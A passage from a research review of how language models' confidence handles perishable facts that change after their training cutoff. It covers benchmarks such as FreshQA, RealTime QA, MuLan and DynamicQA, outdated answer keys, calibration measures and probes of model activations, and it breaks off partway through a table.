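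The higher scores also don't show that models have become better at doubting old answers. A model with a later cutoff has fewer outdated answers to give, so its accuracy rises even if it is just as sure of those that remain. Zhang and colleagues add that FreshQA's questions stay the same and their answers often change slowly and predictably, so strong models can answer many of them through reasoning or partial memorisation.

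### RealTime QA

*RealTime QA* (Kasai, Sakaguchi and colleagues, 2022) took its questions from the weekly news quizzes of CNN, USA Today and The Week. Every Saturday the researchers posted about 30 multiple-choice questions, and anyone could submit a system's answers until the next set came out. The first year of testing, up to June 2023, covered 1,470 questions. When the researchers answered 300 of them using Google, they got 96.7% right.

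The researchers tested a later version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. It answered 44.9% of multiple-choice questions correctly from memory and 66.5% when the prompt included the opening paragraphs of five articles from a Google search. Without options to choose from, its answers matched the answer key exactly in 15.3% of cases from memory and 34.6% with the articles. The researchers put the share of questions that needed no recent knowledge at 10 to 12%. For example, in the week that Microsoft retired Internet Explorer, one question asked what year the browser first came out.

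GPT-3 tended to return outdated answers when the retrieved articles did not contain the right one. A question from July 2022 asked which head of state had announced his resignation that week, and the expected answer was Boris Johnson, then the British prime minister. The search returned articles from 2021 about the resignation of New York governor Andrew Cuomo, and GPT-3 answered Cuomo. Kasai and colleagues suggest that it should have reported that it lacked the evidence.

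The Cuomo error is weak evidence about GPT-3's memory, since the name was in the articles. Without articles, GPT-3's answer to the same question was that Shinzo Abe, the Japanese prime minister, had announced his resignation "this week". Abe had announced it in August 2020. The prompt included the date of the question, but the answer placed an event from GPT-3's training data almost two years too late, with no sign of doubt.

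Outdated articles still mislead newer models, though much less than older ones. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 mini on questions from FreshQA and two other sets. The model's accuracy was 70.8% when it received only pages with the right answer and 64.6% when outdated pages were mixed in. Questions about the news are now fairly easy for models with good search results. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) reports that the best systems scored roughly 60% on RealTime QA in 2022 and in the low 80s by 2024. In its own test, the best chatbots scored about 95% on questions written each day from that day's news.

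RealTime QA could have measured confidence with little extra work. Kasai and colleagues computed the average log probability of each option's tokens and took the option with the highest average as the model's answer. This ranks options in the same way as the token probability defined earlier, but they recorded only whether the top option was right. When they replaced one option at random with "none of the above", GPT-3's accuracy from memory fell from 44.9% to 34.1%. GPT-3 may have favoured familiar answers too strongly, or "none of the above" may just be an unlikely string of words to follow a question.

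### New events and new answers

FreshQA's perishable questions are mostly old questions whose answers change, such as "Who is the prime minister of the United Kingdom?" Most RealTime QA questions are about new events, such as "Who became prime minister of the United Kingdom in July 2026?" The wording of the second example shows that the prime minister has changed.

A model only has to detect that it has no information to handle a question about a new event, but when an answer has changed since training, it has to lower its confidence in a claim that thousands of training articles supported. A model might do well on one kind of question and badly on the other, so a score on new events cannot replace a score on changed answers.

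LiveNewsBench's questions are about recent events, and answering them requires combining information from several news articles. Without search, Gemini 3 Pro got 20.5% of them right, compared with 74.3% on FreshQA. The questions are deliberately hard, so their newness may not account for the whole difference. Zhang and colleagues also told the model that wrote the questions to avoid any whose answers might change later, which keeps the answer key valid but deliberately leaves perishable answers out of the set.

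### Answer keys that have gone out of date

Most question sets are never updated. In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) examined five that are widely used to test factual accuracy. They had a language model pick out the time-sensitive questions, those whose factual answers can change, then searched the web in July 2025 for the current answers. The last column of the table is the product of the two before it.

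| Question set | Released | Time-sensitive questions | Outdated keys among these | Outdated keys among all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 2017 | 2% | 37% | 0.8% |
| BoolQ | 2019 | 14% | 64% | 8.8% |
| Natural Questions | 2019 | 10% | 24% | 2.5% |
| TruthfulQA | 2022 | 20% | 37% | 7.2% |
| SelfAware | 2023 | 11% | 28% | 3.2% |

An outdated answer key can distort measurements of a model's confidence. SelfAware's key gives China as the most populous country, but India has since overtaken it. A model that is 95% sure of India is marked wrong and looks overconfident, while one that is 95% sure of China looks well calibrated. Scoring against this key therefore rewards confidence in an outdated answer, which is what a study of outdated answers is meant to detect.

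If 2.5% of the answer keys in Natural Questions are wrong, they can change the expected calibration error (ECE) for the whole set by at most 0.025. For the time-sensitive questions alone, the limit is ten times as high, which is enough to hide a sizeable effect or produce a false one.

The percentages are rough. Annotators checked 105 of the web answers and judged about 90% of them accurate. If every wrong web answer made a valid key look outdated, the true figure for Natural Questions would be about 14% rather than 24%. The BoolQ figure is especially hard to believe. BoolQ's questions all have yes-or-no answers, so random guessing would match about half of the keys, but the web answers matched only 36%. Some of the mismatches may come from differences in wording between the two answers.

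Across the five sets, models lost credit for giving the current answer on 8 to 24% of time-sensitive questions. GPT-4o mini had the highest rate on four of the sets. But GPT-4o mini also extracted the current answers from the search results, which may have made its answers look more up to date than they were.

FreshQA's updates reduce this problem, although Vu and colleagues acknowledge that answers can go out of date between updates. *DyKnow* (Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi, 2024) instead looks up the correct answers in Wikidata at the time of the test. Wikidata also keeps former answers, so *DyKnow* can grade a reply as correct, outdated or irrelevant. For Cristiano Ronaldo's club, it would grade Juventus as outdated and the Lakers, a basketball team, as irrelevant, whereas FreshQA would mark both as wrong.

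DyKnow covers 130 facts about politicians, athletes and the heads of organisations. Scored against an answer key from December 2023, GPT-4 gave correct answers for 80% of the facts, outdated answers for 13% and irrelevant answers for 7%. GPT-2, from 2019, gave correct answers for 26% and outdated answers for 42%. The scoring favours the models, because Mousavi and colleagues asked about each fact in three ways and counted the fact as correct if any of the three replies was correct.

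The researchers also measured how often the three replies agreed, a rough indicator of confidence, but reported it only for each model as a whole. Separate figures for correct and outdated answers would be needed to show whether models were less sure of the outdated ones. The chatbots were also instructed to reply with only a name, which ruled out caveats.

### Calibration studies that remove perishable answers

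Researchers who measure confidence often remove questions whose answers have changed or could change. Wang and Holmes (2024), in *On Subjective Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration in Natural Language Generation*, compared ways of measuring uncertainty on five question sets. They removed questions with clearly outdated answers from two of these, TriviaQA and a version of Natural Questions, because both were much older than the models. Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov (2026), in *Shared Doubt*, trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to estimate whether an answer is right. They tested whether the probe also works in languages it was not trained on, and excluded all time-sensitive questions from one of their two datasets.

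Both decisions make sense for the study's purpose. Wang and Holmes wanted to compare measures of uncertainty, and a wrong answer key would have penalised good measures. But the resulting calibration scores apply to answers that mostly stay true. Kyriakou and colleagues report an ECE of about 0.12 for their probe on French questions, but a user can't judge from that figure how far to trust the probe on the name of a prime minister. In Zhang and Choi's experiment, which kept questions whose answers change, T5's ECE doubled between the 2018 and 2021 answers.

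Removing only the questions with outdated answer keys keeps those whose answers could have changed but didn't, and a model that never lowers its confidence looks well calibrated on them. Removing all time-sensitive questions leaves no way to measure whether a model lowers its confidence when an answer may have changed. Under either filter, a model could be as sure that Keir Starmer is the UK's prime minister as that London is its capital without its calibration score getting worse.

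### What a direct test would need

A direct test would compare a model's confidence in three groups of answers:

1. perishable answers that have changed since the cutoff;
2. perishable answers that have not changed;
3. stable answers.

A model relying on memory can do little better than chance at telling answers that have changed since its training from those that could have changed but didn't. It can do slightly better if, for instance, it knows that a term of office was about to end. The main sign that a model allows for possible changes is therefore lower confidence in both kinds of answer than in answers that are stable.

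The proportion of questions whose answers have changed affects how well calibrated a model appears. Suppose a model is 95% accurate at its cutoff, the answers that can change last two years on average, and the test takes place six months later. About 22% of those answers will have changed, so the model's confidence in them should be about 74%. If the researchers use equal numbers of changed and unchanged answers, its accuracy will be only about 48%, and a model with the right confidence will look badly overconfident. Researchers therefore have to measure calibration on the natural mix of questions, even if a balanced sample is more convenient for other comparisons.

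Researchers would need a fairly large test, with about 450 questions whose answers can change, to find 100 answers that had changed after six months. In DyKnow, 13% of GPT-4's answers were outdated, which is only about 17 answers.

#### Equal difficulty

The changing and stable questions must also be equally difficult, which FreshQA's classes are not. A model may be less sure of a team's coach than of a country's capital because fewer articles mention the coach, or because those articles name several past coaches. A better stable counterpart to "Who is the prime minister?" is "Who was the prime minister in March 2012?", since both answers come from the same list of prime ministers.

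Researchers could also ask each question twice, once about the cutoff date and once about the present. If a model is 90% sure who held a post at its May 2026 cutoff and 90% sure who holds it now, it has not discounted its answer for the time that has passed. The same is true if it is 60% sure of both. Comparing the two confidence levels separates discounting from uncertainty caused by gaps in the model's knowledge or by conflicting old articles.

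Another way to keep difficulty constant is to put the same question to models with different cutoffs. A model trained up to May 2026 has an outdated answer to the question about the British prime minister, while one trained up to September has the current answer. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) makes this kind of comparison, matching the people and organisations in its questions across models. The paper also restricts its main tests to years after the cutoff, because including earlier years inflated the results.

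#### Confidence and the date

Testers should record token probability, stated confidence and any caveats the model adds unprompted, because these can indicate different levels of confidence. They should also grade the answer separately from the confidence. A reply such as "It was Starmer as of May 2026, but that may have changed" would then count as an outdated name with an appropriate warning, rather than simply as an error.

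Finally, question sets should include each question both with and without the current date. If confidence is too high only when the date is missing, the model may have assumed that little time had passed. If it is too high in both cases, not knowing the date can't fully explain the overconfidence.

Researchers can also vary the date they give the model. If a model was 95% sure of the kind of answer that stays correct for two years on average, it should be about 91% sure when told that one month has passed since its cutoff, and 35% sure when told that two years have. Researchers can check whether its confidence falls without waiting two years, but they need the real answers from that date to measure calibration.

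A test that adds dates to questions should add the same dates to questions with stable answers as a control, because a date can affect a model for reasons unrelated to the age of its answer. When Kasai and colleagues added the date to questions that GPT-3 answered from memory, its accuracy over six weeks fell from 45.8% to 39.7%. They suggest that GPT-3 had rarely or never seen such recent dates in training. If a date lowers a model's confidence about who was prime minister in 2012 as much as about who is prime minister now, the model is reacting to the unfamiliar date.

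## Whether models recognise changeable answers and are less sure of them

A model can recognise that an answer is changeable without being any less sure of it. Researchers therefore need to measure both whether a model can label questions as stable or changeable when asked, and whether it is less confident in changeable answers when it just answers the questions. Models from the last few years label questions fairly well. They are also somewhat less confident in changeable answers, but this could have several causes unrelated to time.

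### Labelling questions as stable or perishable

*Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?* (Pletenev, Marina and colleagues, 2025) introduced EverGreenQA, a set of 4,757 questions in seven languages. Most of the questions came from users of an AI chat assistant, and linguists labelled each one "evergreen" (the answer is stable) or "mutable" (the answer can change). Because most of the users' questions were mutable, the researchers added 1,449 evergreen ones written by OpenAI's GPT-4.1. They kept 1,270 questions for testing.

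The researchers gave twelve language models ten labelled examples, had them label the test questions, and scored the results with a weighted F1. For each label, this score combines how often a model was right when it used the label with how many of the questions that should have had the label got it. A perfect score is 1, and random guessing scored 0.637. If the two labels were equally common, guessing would score about 0.5, so roughly three quarters of the test questions probably had the same label.

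Llama 3.1 70B averaged 0.875 over the seven languages, Qwen 2.5 32B 0.874 and GPT-4.1 0.807. Two versions of Microsoft's Phi-3 did worse than guessing. EG-E5, a small classifier that the researchers trained for the task, scored 0.906.

The classifier only slightly outperformed the best language models, and it had the advantage of learning from 3,487 questions labelled by the same team of linguists, so it could pick up their conventions. For instance, the linguists usually counted a fact as established if it had stayed the same for 20 to 30 years, but the language models weren't told this. Some of the models' apparent errors may therefore be reasonable disagreements about how to label a question. That might also explain why Qwen's 72B version, at 0.791, did worse than its 32B version.

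Researchers already use models for this kind of labelling. Kyriakou and colleagues had a language model pick out the time-sensitive questions in their data so they could remove them. Their instructions gave a question about the prime minister of Japan as an example of a time-sensitive one, and a question about the capital of Argentina as an example of one that isn't.

### Records, populations and the largest economy in Africa

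Questions about prime ministers and capitals are easy to label, but the wording of many others doesn't show how long the answer will last. The linguists labelled a question about the world's largest lakes as stable and one about which country has the longest railway as changeable, although both are about records. Telling them apart requires knowing that countries keep building railways, while nobody expects to discover another lake that large.

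EG-E5 made mistakes in both directions on such questions. It labelled the most popular social network as stable, and the oldest currency and the length of the shortest war in history as perishable. It wrongly labelled stable answers as perishable twice as often as the reverse. This is the safer mistake for a system meant to avoid outdated answers, though it would lead to needless doubt. Pletenev and colleagues analysed only the classifier's errors in this way, so the language models may make mistakes on different questions.

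The question "What is the largest economy in Africa?" gives especially little sign that its answer can change. It is worded much like a question about the largest lake in Africa, and no election or fixed term signals when the ranking might change. The answer in SQuAD, a widely used question set, was Nigeria, but by 2025 the correct answer was South Africa. Pletenev and colleagues list this among the less predictable changes, along with who is fifth in line to the British throne.

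Populations raise a different problem because they change constantly but slowly. One question set gives the population of Hong Kong as 7.2 million, and the 2025 figure is 7.4 million. An answer of "about 7 million" would have been right both times, while an exact count would have been wrong within a day. Whether an answer goes out of date therefore depends on how precisely the model states it, which a single label for the question can't capture.

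Some labels also depend on recent events. The number of books Stephen King has written can grow as long as he is alive, but EG-E5 wrongly labelled it as stable. The same kind of question usually has a stable answer once the author has died, so the correct label depends on whether the author is still alive. A model can't determine this from its training data alone if the author was alive at its training cutoff.

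### How soon an answer will change

To set the right confidence, a model also needs to know roughly how long an answer usually stays correct. *How often do Answers Change?* tests whether models can sort questions into 12 classes, from those whose answers change within an hour to those whose answers never change.

The researchers treated as correct the class that another model, Llama 3.3 70B, chose most often when given each question 13 times. Six graduate students checked a sample of 240 questions, with three students labelling each one. Their majority choice matched the model's for 76% of the sample.

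Of the six models tested, Google's Gemma 3 27B chose the exact class most often, for 52% of the questions when the prompt included examples. Random guessing would get about 8%. If the class next to the correct one also counts, Gemma's score rises to 79%, and Qwen 2.5 72B reached 81% when it reasoned step by step. The students agreed with only 76% of the labels, so even a model with good judgement would fall well short of 100% on exact matches.

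Misjudging how long an answer lasts by just one class can still affect confidence considerably. Suppose an answer lasts one year on average, but the model puts it in the next class and assumes three years. If the risk of change is constant, a starting confidence of 0.95 should fall to 0.58 six months after the cutoff. With the model's estimate, it falls only to 0.80. Mistaking a few days for a week would do no harm, because after six months the answer has almost certainly changed either way. Such errors matter only when the durations are not too far from the time since the cutoff.

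For 1,121 of the 4,031 questions, how soon the answer changes depends on the circumstances. The leader of the Olympic medal table, for example, can change within hours during the Games but doesn't change between them. Without a description of the circumstances, Gemma chose the right class for 42% of these questions and 56% of the others.

The researchers then gave Gemma the same question with two different descriptions, each calling for a different class. It was right 47% of the time with one description and 45% with the other, but right with both only 15% of the time. If the two results were independent, it would have been right with both about 21% of the time. The lower figure suggests that Gemma often gave the same class whatever the description. A model like that might predict that Starmer would serve the usual two years in office even if its prompt mentioned a challenge to his leadership.

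### Labelling skill and uncertainty

Pletenev and colleagues also checked whether models are less certain about perishable questions. They took 200 stable and 200 perishable questions from their test set and measured the uncertainty of 11 of the 12 models in two ways. Perplexity is the inverse of the average token probability described earlier, so an average of 0.8 gives a perplexity of 1.25. Mean token entropy measures how widely the model spreads probability over possible tokens at each step.

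Uncertainty was higher for perishable questions in every model, but not by much. The correlations between uncertainty and perishability were between 0.17 and 0.35, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. If uncertainty roughly follows a bell curve, a model given one perishable and one stable question would be less certain about the perishable one 60 to 70% of the time (an AUROC between 0.60 and 0.70).

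The table compares this with how well some of the models labelled questions.

| Model | Labelling score (guessing: 0.637) | Correlation of perishability with perplexity | Correlation of perishability with entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.875 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.874 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.838 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.711 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.674 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
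| Phi-3 medium, 128k | 0.366 | 0.27 | 0.32 |

Llama 3.1 70B was the best at labelling, but its uncertainty was among the least related to whether a question was perishable. The 8B version labelled questions barely better than chance, but its uncertainty was more closely related to perishability. Across all 11 models, the labelling score had a correlation of only about 0.1 with the strength of the correlation between entropy and perishability. Eleven models are too few to be conclusive, but these results provide no evidence that models use their ability to recognise perishable questions when they answer. Pletenev and colleagues see a weak trend towards stronger correlations in larger models, but the two Llama models show the opposite.

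#### Adding perishability to a confidence score

If a model doesn't account for how likely an answer is to change, a separate program could. Pletenev and colleagues tested this with Llama 3.1 8B on six question sets. They trained a program to predict whether each of the model's answers was right, first using only a measure of the model's uncertainty, then adding EG-E5's estimate of how likely the correct answer was to stay the same.

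They call this estimate a strong signal because the best result in 16 of 18 comparisons involved it. But AUROC rose by less than 0.01 on average across the five measures of uncertainty and six question sets, with individual changes ranging from a loss of 0.09 to a gain of 0.14. On its own, the estimate had an AUROC between 0.47 and 0.52, about the same as guessing.

The estimate could hardly have done better on these question sets. In Natural Questions, only 18% of the questions were perishable, and the model got 34% of these right, compared with 40% of the stable ones. With so small a difference, labelling each question as stable or perishable can separate right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only about 0.52. The answer keys were also old, so some outdated answers counted as correct. The result is therefore weak evidence of how useful the estimate would be for questions about the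 present, where Zhang and Choi's discount for duration did improve calibration.

GPT-4o, a widely used model, does seem to have acted on perishability when it decided whether to search the web before answering in ChatGPT's web interface. Its decisions on the same 400 questions had a correlation of at least 0.66 with the linguists' labels, compared with 0.20 to 0.36 for measures of uncertainty. This comparison is a little unfair, because the uncertainty measures came from the 11 other models. OpenAI may also have trained GPT-4o to search when asked certain kinds of question. Such training wouldn't make it less sure of an outdated answer when it has no search tool.

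### MuLan and the confidence of six small models

Fierro, Garneau and colleagues (2024), in *MULAN*, designed a test specifically to find out whether models are less confident about facts that change. They took 35 relations from Wikidata, such as "capital" or "head coach", and sorted them into three classes:

- **Immutable-1:** 12 relations that normally have one lasting answer, such as a country's capital or a person's place of birth.
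- **Immutable-N:** 10 relations with several lasting answers, such as the countries that border France.
- **Mutable:** 13 relations whose answers change, such as a team's head coach or a city's head of government.

Immutable-N, which covers facts with several answers that don't change, is a control. A football player may have played for several clubs, and France has several neighbours. Because models see their training text in shuffled order, both cases may look to them like one subject with many answers. If models are less confident about the player's club only because they have read several names, they should be equally unsure about France's neighbours.

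The researchers collected about 47,000 queries, with up to 1,500 well-known subjects for each relation, and wrote each query in five ways. They tested the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, Llama-2 and Falcon models, and a version of each trained to follow instructions. They measured confidence by the probability of the answer's first token. Their F1 score measures word overlap with a correct answer, from 0 to 100, and differs from the labelling score above.

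| Model | F1, Immutable-1 | F1, Immutable-N | F1, mutable | Confidence, Immutable-1 | Confidence, Immutable-N | Confidence, mutable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 55.1 | 48.5 | 24.6 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| Alpaca (from LLaMA) | 53.1 | 49.9 | 31.8 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| Llama-2 | 59.1 | 50.7 | 26.6 | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Llama-2-Chat | 56.4 | 50.9 | 32.1 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Falcon | 50.9 | 45.2 | 17.3 | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
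| Falcon-Instruct | 48.2 | 45.2 | 24.0 | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.28 |

All six models were least confident about mutable facts, but for Llama-2-Chat the difference was small. Its confidence fell only from 0.88 on Immutable-1 facts to 0.79 on mutable ones, while its F1 score fell from 56 to 32. Someone who judged its answers by confidence alone would hardly notice how much worse the mutable ones were.

Llama-2 without chat training distinguished the two kinds of fact much more clearly. Its confidence fell from 0.55 for facts with one lasting answer to 0.28 for mutable facts, roughly in line with its F1 score. Chat training therefore raised confidence by 0.33 for facts with one lasting answer and by 0.51 for mutable facts, though the F1 score for mutable facts rose by less than six points. Some of this increase may arise because chat models tend to begin replies with the same few words, which would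 make the first token easy to predict whatever the answer is.

The first token's probability is a crude measure of confidence for names too. The probability of "David" as the first word in the name of a British prime minister combines the probabilities of David Cameron and David Lloyd George, so it can be high even when the probability is split between the two men.

MuLan also doesn't test whether answers are outdated. A model gets full marks for any answer listed in Wikidata, including former ones. For example, any of the three names listed for Rafael Nadal's coach counts as correct. The low scores for mutable facts therefore don't come from changes after the training cutoff, and the figures for Llama-2-Chat don't measure its overconfidence in outdated answers.

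The fall in its F1 score is probably exaggerated as well, because Wikidata lists only one answer for some mutable facts that have had several. When Fierro and colleagues left these facts out, the score for mutable facts rose from 32.1 to 40.8. That puts it about 16 points below the score for Immutable-1 instead of 24, which is still a large fall compared with the small change in confidence.

### Other reasons for lower confidence

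MuLan's results fit the idea that models are less sure of facts because those facts could change, but also at least three other explanations: the models had read several answers, knew less about the subjects, or faced harder questions.

#### Several answers

Having several answers accounts for part of the fall in confidence from Immutable-1 to mutable facts. Depending on the model, between a third and three fifths of that fall was already present in the control class, Immutable-N, where the answers don't change. From Immutable-N to mutable facts, confidence fell by a further 0.04 for Llama-2-Chat and by up to 0.13 for the other models.

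The number of answers in Wikidata doesn't explain this further fall. Immutable-N relations have about six listed answers per subject on average and mutable relations about three, so one would expect models to be more confident about the mutable facts. But Wikidata leaves out many former office-holders and coaches whose names may appear in the training text, so its lists may understate how many names the models had to choose from.

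#### Rarity and difficulty

The subjects of the mutable facts were also less well known. They had pages in an average of 65 language editions of Wikipedia, compared with 87 for Immutable-1 and 103 for Immutable-N. Obscurity can't explain why confidence was lower for Immutable-N than for Immutable-1, since the Immutable-N subjects were the best known. But it may well explain some of the further drop in confidence for mutable facts.

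Some stable questions are easy because they have few possible answers. Llama-2-Chat had an F1 score of 88 when asked which continent a place is on, which is one of the Immutable-1 relations. Its score for heads of government was 11, probably because many of them are mayors of cities that the model had learned little about. If a model is more confident in "Europe" than in a mayor's name, that doesn't show it has estimated how long either answer will last.

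In MuLan, however, confidence was only slightly higher for right answers than for wrong ones, so having more wrong answers among the mutable facts would by itself lower average confidence very little. Difficulty could still matter in other ways. For example, confidence might depend on how many possible answers a question has, whether or not the model gets it right.

MuLan mislabels some facts as mutable or immutable. Pletenev and colleagues point out that MuLan treats a town's twin towns as immutable, although towns can end such partnerships. MuLan also classifies whole relations rather than individual facts, so a person's employer is mutable even if the person died a century ago. Such errors would tend to make the difference between the classes look smaller than it is.

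#### A test that counts edits

In *DYNAMICQA*, Marjanović, Yu and colleagues (2024) classified individual facts instead of relations. They counted a fact as temporal if Wikidata users had edited it more than once and as static if no user had ever edited it. They put about 2,500 questions of each kind to three small models, asking each question ten times. They then grouped answers with the same meaning and measured how widely the answers were spread across these groups, which is called semantic entropy.

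| Model | Semantic entropy, static facts | Semantic entropy, temporal facts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 17.71 | 17.35 |
| Mistral | 11.49 | 11.74 |
| Qwen2 | 10.43 | 11.09 |

The differences are small, and Llama-2 was slightly more uncertain about the static facts. This is much less encouraging than MuLan's results, but the test was not very sensitive. Most questions were about obscure subjects, and without help the models got only 7 to 13% right. A model that doesn't know an answer will be uncertain of it regardless of whether it can change. The number of edits is also only a rough guide to whether a fact changes, since a user may edit an entry to fix a mistake, and an entry nobody has edited may be out of date.

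The two studies also found different results on how readily models give up an old answer. Fierro and colleagues asked models to imagine that a fact had changed and then repeated the question. Llama-2-Chat gave the new answer for 53% of mutable facts and 40% of Immutable-1 facts, and three of the other models also changed their answers most readily for mutable facts. Marjanović and colleagues gave models Wikipedia passages with a replaced answer, and all three models accepted the replacement more often for static facts. Llama-2 accepted it for 78% of static facts and 61% of temporal ones.

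Marjanović and colleagues think the disagreement comes from the different ways of deciding which facts are changeable. The instruction to imagine a change may also matter, because a model can follow it without treating the new answer as true. Either way, this evidence doesn't establish that models are less confident in changeable answers than in stable ones.

### Recognising change and allowing for it

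Even if a model is less confident in changeable answers because they can change, it may still not account for how old they are. MuLan's queries contained no date, so the models' confidence could at most reflect an assumption about how much time had passed since training.

Questions whose answer could change but hasn't yet would also help to show whether a model is less sure because it recognises that the answer can change or because it has read many names. For example, a company still run by its founder has had only one chief executive, though it could appoint another at any time. If a model is less sure of the founder's name than of an equally well-known stable fact, the number of names can't be the reason.

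The other kind of question involves many names but has a stable answer. The Soviet Union had several leaders, for example, but the identity of the last one can no longer change. A model whose confidence depends only on how many names it has read should be about as unsure of the last Soviet leader as of the present leader of a comparable country. It should be surer of the Soviet leader if its confidence depends on the chance that the answer has changed.

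### Evidence from inside the models

A model may contain information about whether a fact can change even if its confidence doesn't reflect it. To test for this, Fierro and colleagues trained a probe to tell mutable facts from immutable ones using activations from the model's last layer. They trained it on three relations of each class and tested it on relations it had not seen. A probe trained and tested on the same relations could simply learn that the "head coach" relation is mutable.

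The probe distinguished mutable facts from Immutable-1 facts with an accuracy mostly between 0.85 and 0.89, and from Immutable-N facts with an accuracy between 0.74 and 0.88. A simple classifier that used only the words in the query templates reached 0.64 and 0.60 respectively, so the wording explains only part of the result.

The researchers also measured how much information the probe needed to learn the labels, by counting the bits needed to transmit them with the probe's help. Distinguishing mutable facts from Immutable-1 took between about 490 and 780 bits, depending on the model, compared with more than 4,300 bits when the researchers gave each relation a random label. The distinction between mutable and immutable facts is therefore much easier to extract from the activations than an arbitrary division of the same relations.

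The subjects' fame doesn't explain the result either. In one group of subjects with similar numbers of Wikipedia pages, the probe was right about 85 to 95% of the time, while a rule that labelled facts about lesser-known subjects as mutable would have been right 46% of the time.

The probe could also be using the type of answer as a shortcut. In two of the three mutable relations used for training, the answer is a person, while the answers in the three Immutable-1 relations are places and languages. A probe that only detected people would be right for about 70% of the relations in the test, which is better than using the wording alone but worse than the actual probe. Fierro and colleagues' conclusion that the activations contain information about mutability seems sound, but the probe's accuracy probably overstates how much of that information concerns change.

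The probe distinguishes between kinds of fact, such as coaches and birthplaces. It doesn't indicate whether a particular coach has left since the cutoff, and detecting that needs a different probe. The result helps explain how Llama-2-Chat can be so confident about mutable facts. The model contains information that could lower its confidence, but this information has only a small effect on the probability of the answer.

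### Stated confidence

Most studies of stated confidence also leave out answers that change over time. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), which introduced the question set SimpleQA, found that models are more often right when they state higher confidence, but that their stated confidence is consistently too high. Its questions were meant to have answers that don't change, and human annotators checked that they did. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) likewise notes that its test of factual accuracy excludes claims whose truth changes over time.

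*When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is an exception. The study used the October 2025 version of FreshQA, in which half the questions have changeable answers, and 1,500 questions from TriviaQA, where nearly all answers are stable. Each model answered a question, then saw its answer and rated its confidence that the answer was correct from 0 to 100.

Yang and colleagues report accuracy and expected calibration error (ECE) but not average confidence, so the table estimates it by adding the two. The sum equals average confidence if a model is overconfident at every level of confidence, and is otherwise an upper limit. All figures are in percent.

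| Model | TriviaQA, accuracy | TriviaQA, estimated confidence | FreshQA, accuracy | FreshQA, estimated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 79 | 98 | 49 | 82 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 72 | 92 | 39 | 81 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, high effort | 79 | 91 | 48 | 85 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, high effort | 60 | 85 | 40 | 88 |

The pattern resembles the one for Llama-2-Chat in MuLan. Accuracy was 20 to 33 points lower on FreshQA, but estimated confidence was at most 16 points lower. For OpenAI's smaller GPT-OSS model, confidence was not lower at all. These models were therefore far too confident on FreshQA, which has many questions whose answers can go out of date.

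But the results don't show that perishable answers were the cause. A quarter of FreshQA's questions have a false premise, and another quarter have answers that almost never change. Yang and colleagues don't report results separately for the four classes of question. The questions may also be harder than TriviaQA's for reasons unrelated to time. As the paper explains, a model that gives every answer the same confidence will have a higher ECE on any set where it is wrong more often. If its confidence were always 95%, its ECE would be 0.16 at an accuracy of 79% and 0.46 at an accuracy of 49%, whatever the reason for the extra errors.

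Yang and colleagues compare models fairly by weighting right and wrong answers so that both models have the same accuracy. Using this method to compare stable and perishable questions would be misleading, because it would remove both differences in difficulty and the errors caused by changed answers, which a model should allow for. Matching the questions for difficulty beforehand avoids that problem.

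The way researchers measure confidence also affects the results. Yang and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B each FreshQA question ten times and used the share of matching answers as its confidence. This gave an ECE of 0.24, compared with 0.33 for the confidence the model stated. The scores were less inflated, but a model can still score as highly confident by giving the same outdated answer ten times.

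Longer reasoning didn't reliably improve calibration. Turning on reasoning mode raised Qwen3 32B's accuracy on the FreshQA questions from 31% to 42%, but it also raised the expected calibration error of its stated confidence from 0.38 to 0.53. More reasoning also made both GPT-OSS models more accurate but worse calibrated. Only Qwen3 8B improved in both accuracy and calibration.

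## Whether a model carries an internal sign that its answer is out of date

Using a probe for changeable facts, Fierro and colleagues found that a model can contain information about whether an answer is likely to change. A sign that the answer has actually changed would be much more useful, because the model could then add a warning about Starmer without adding one about every other head of government.

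A model's activations can't record a change that happened after its training cutoff. A model whose training data end in May 2026 has the same activations for the same question whether or not Starmer announces his resignation in June. A probe of those activations can therefore detect only what makes a change more or less likely, but it can still do well over many questions if the changes are predictable enough.

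### What such a sign could consist of

The most obvious clues that an answer is out of date are the kind of post and the year in the question. If a model's training data end in 2022, the coach it names for 2026 has probably left, while the owner it names for 2023 is probably still the owner. The training data may mention signs of a coming change, such as a term of office about to end or a leadership contest. Because cutoffs are imprecise, the data may also include a little text from after the official date.

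A model might also retain some trace of when it learned a fact. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in memory*, trained a small Llama model on six sets of facts about people, one set after another, replacing the real names with made-up ones. On people the probe had not been trained on, a probe could tell those in the first set from those in the last with over 90% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Differences in the model's confidence did not explain the result.

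However, developers usually shuffle the training text, so a model doesn't read about events in the order they happened. When the researchers trained their model further on all six sets mixed together, the probe's accuracy fell to about 63%. Even knowing exactly when the model learned an officeholder's name wouldn't show whether that person has since left the post.

### Five classes of answer

Elbadry and colleagues looked directly for an internal sign that a fact had changed. They took 1,342 facts from Wikidata about who headed a government, coached a team, chaired an organisation or owned something, and turned them into 3,511 questions about years from 2010 to 2026. They tested six open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters on these questions. They counted a fact as changed if the correct person or owner for the year in the question took over after the model's training cutoff.

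The researchers sorted the answers into five main classes. The table shows how many of Llama-2's answers were in each class and, where the paper gives it, their average entropy, a measure of uncertainty.

| Class | Changed since the cutoff? | Name the model gives | Llama-2's answers | Average entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
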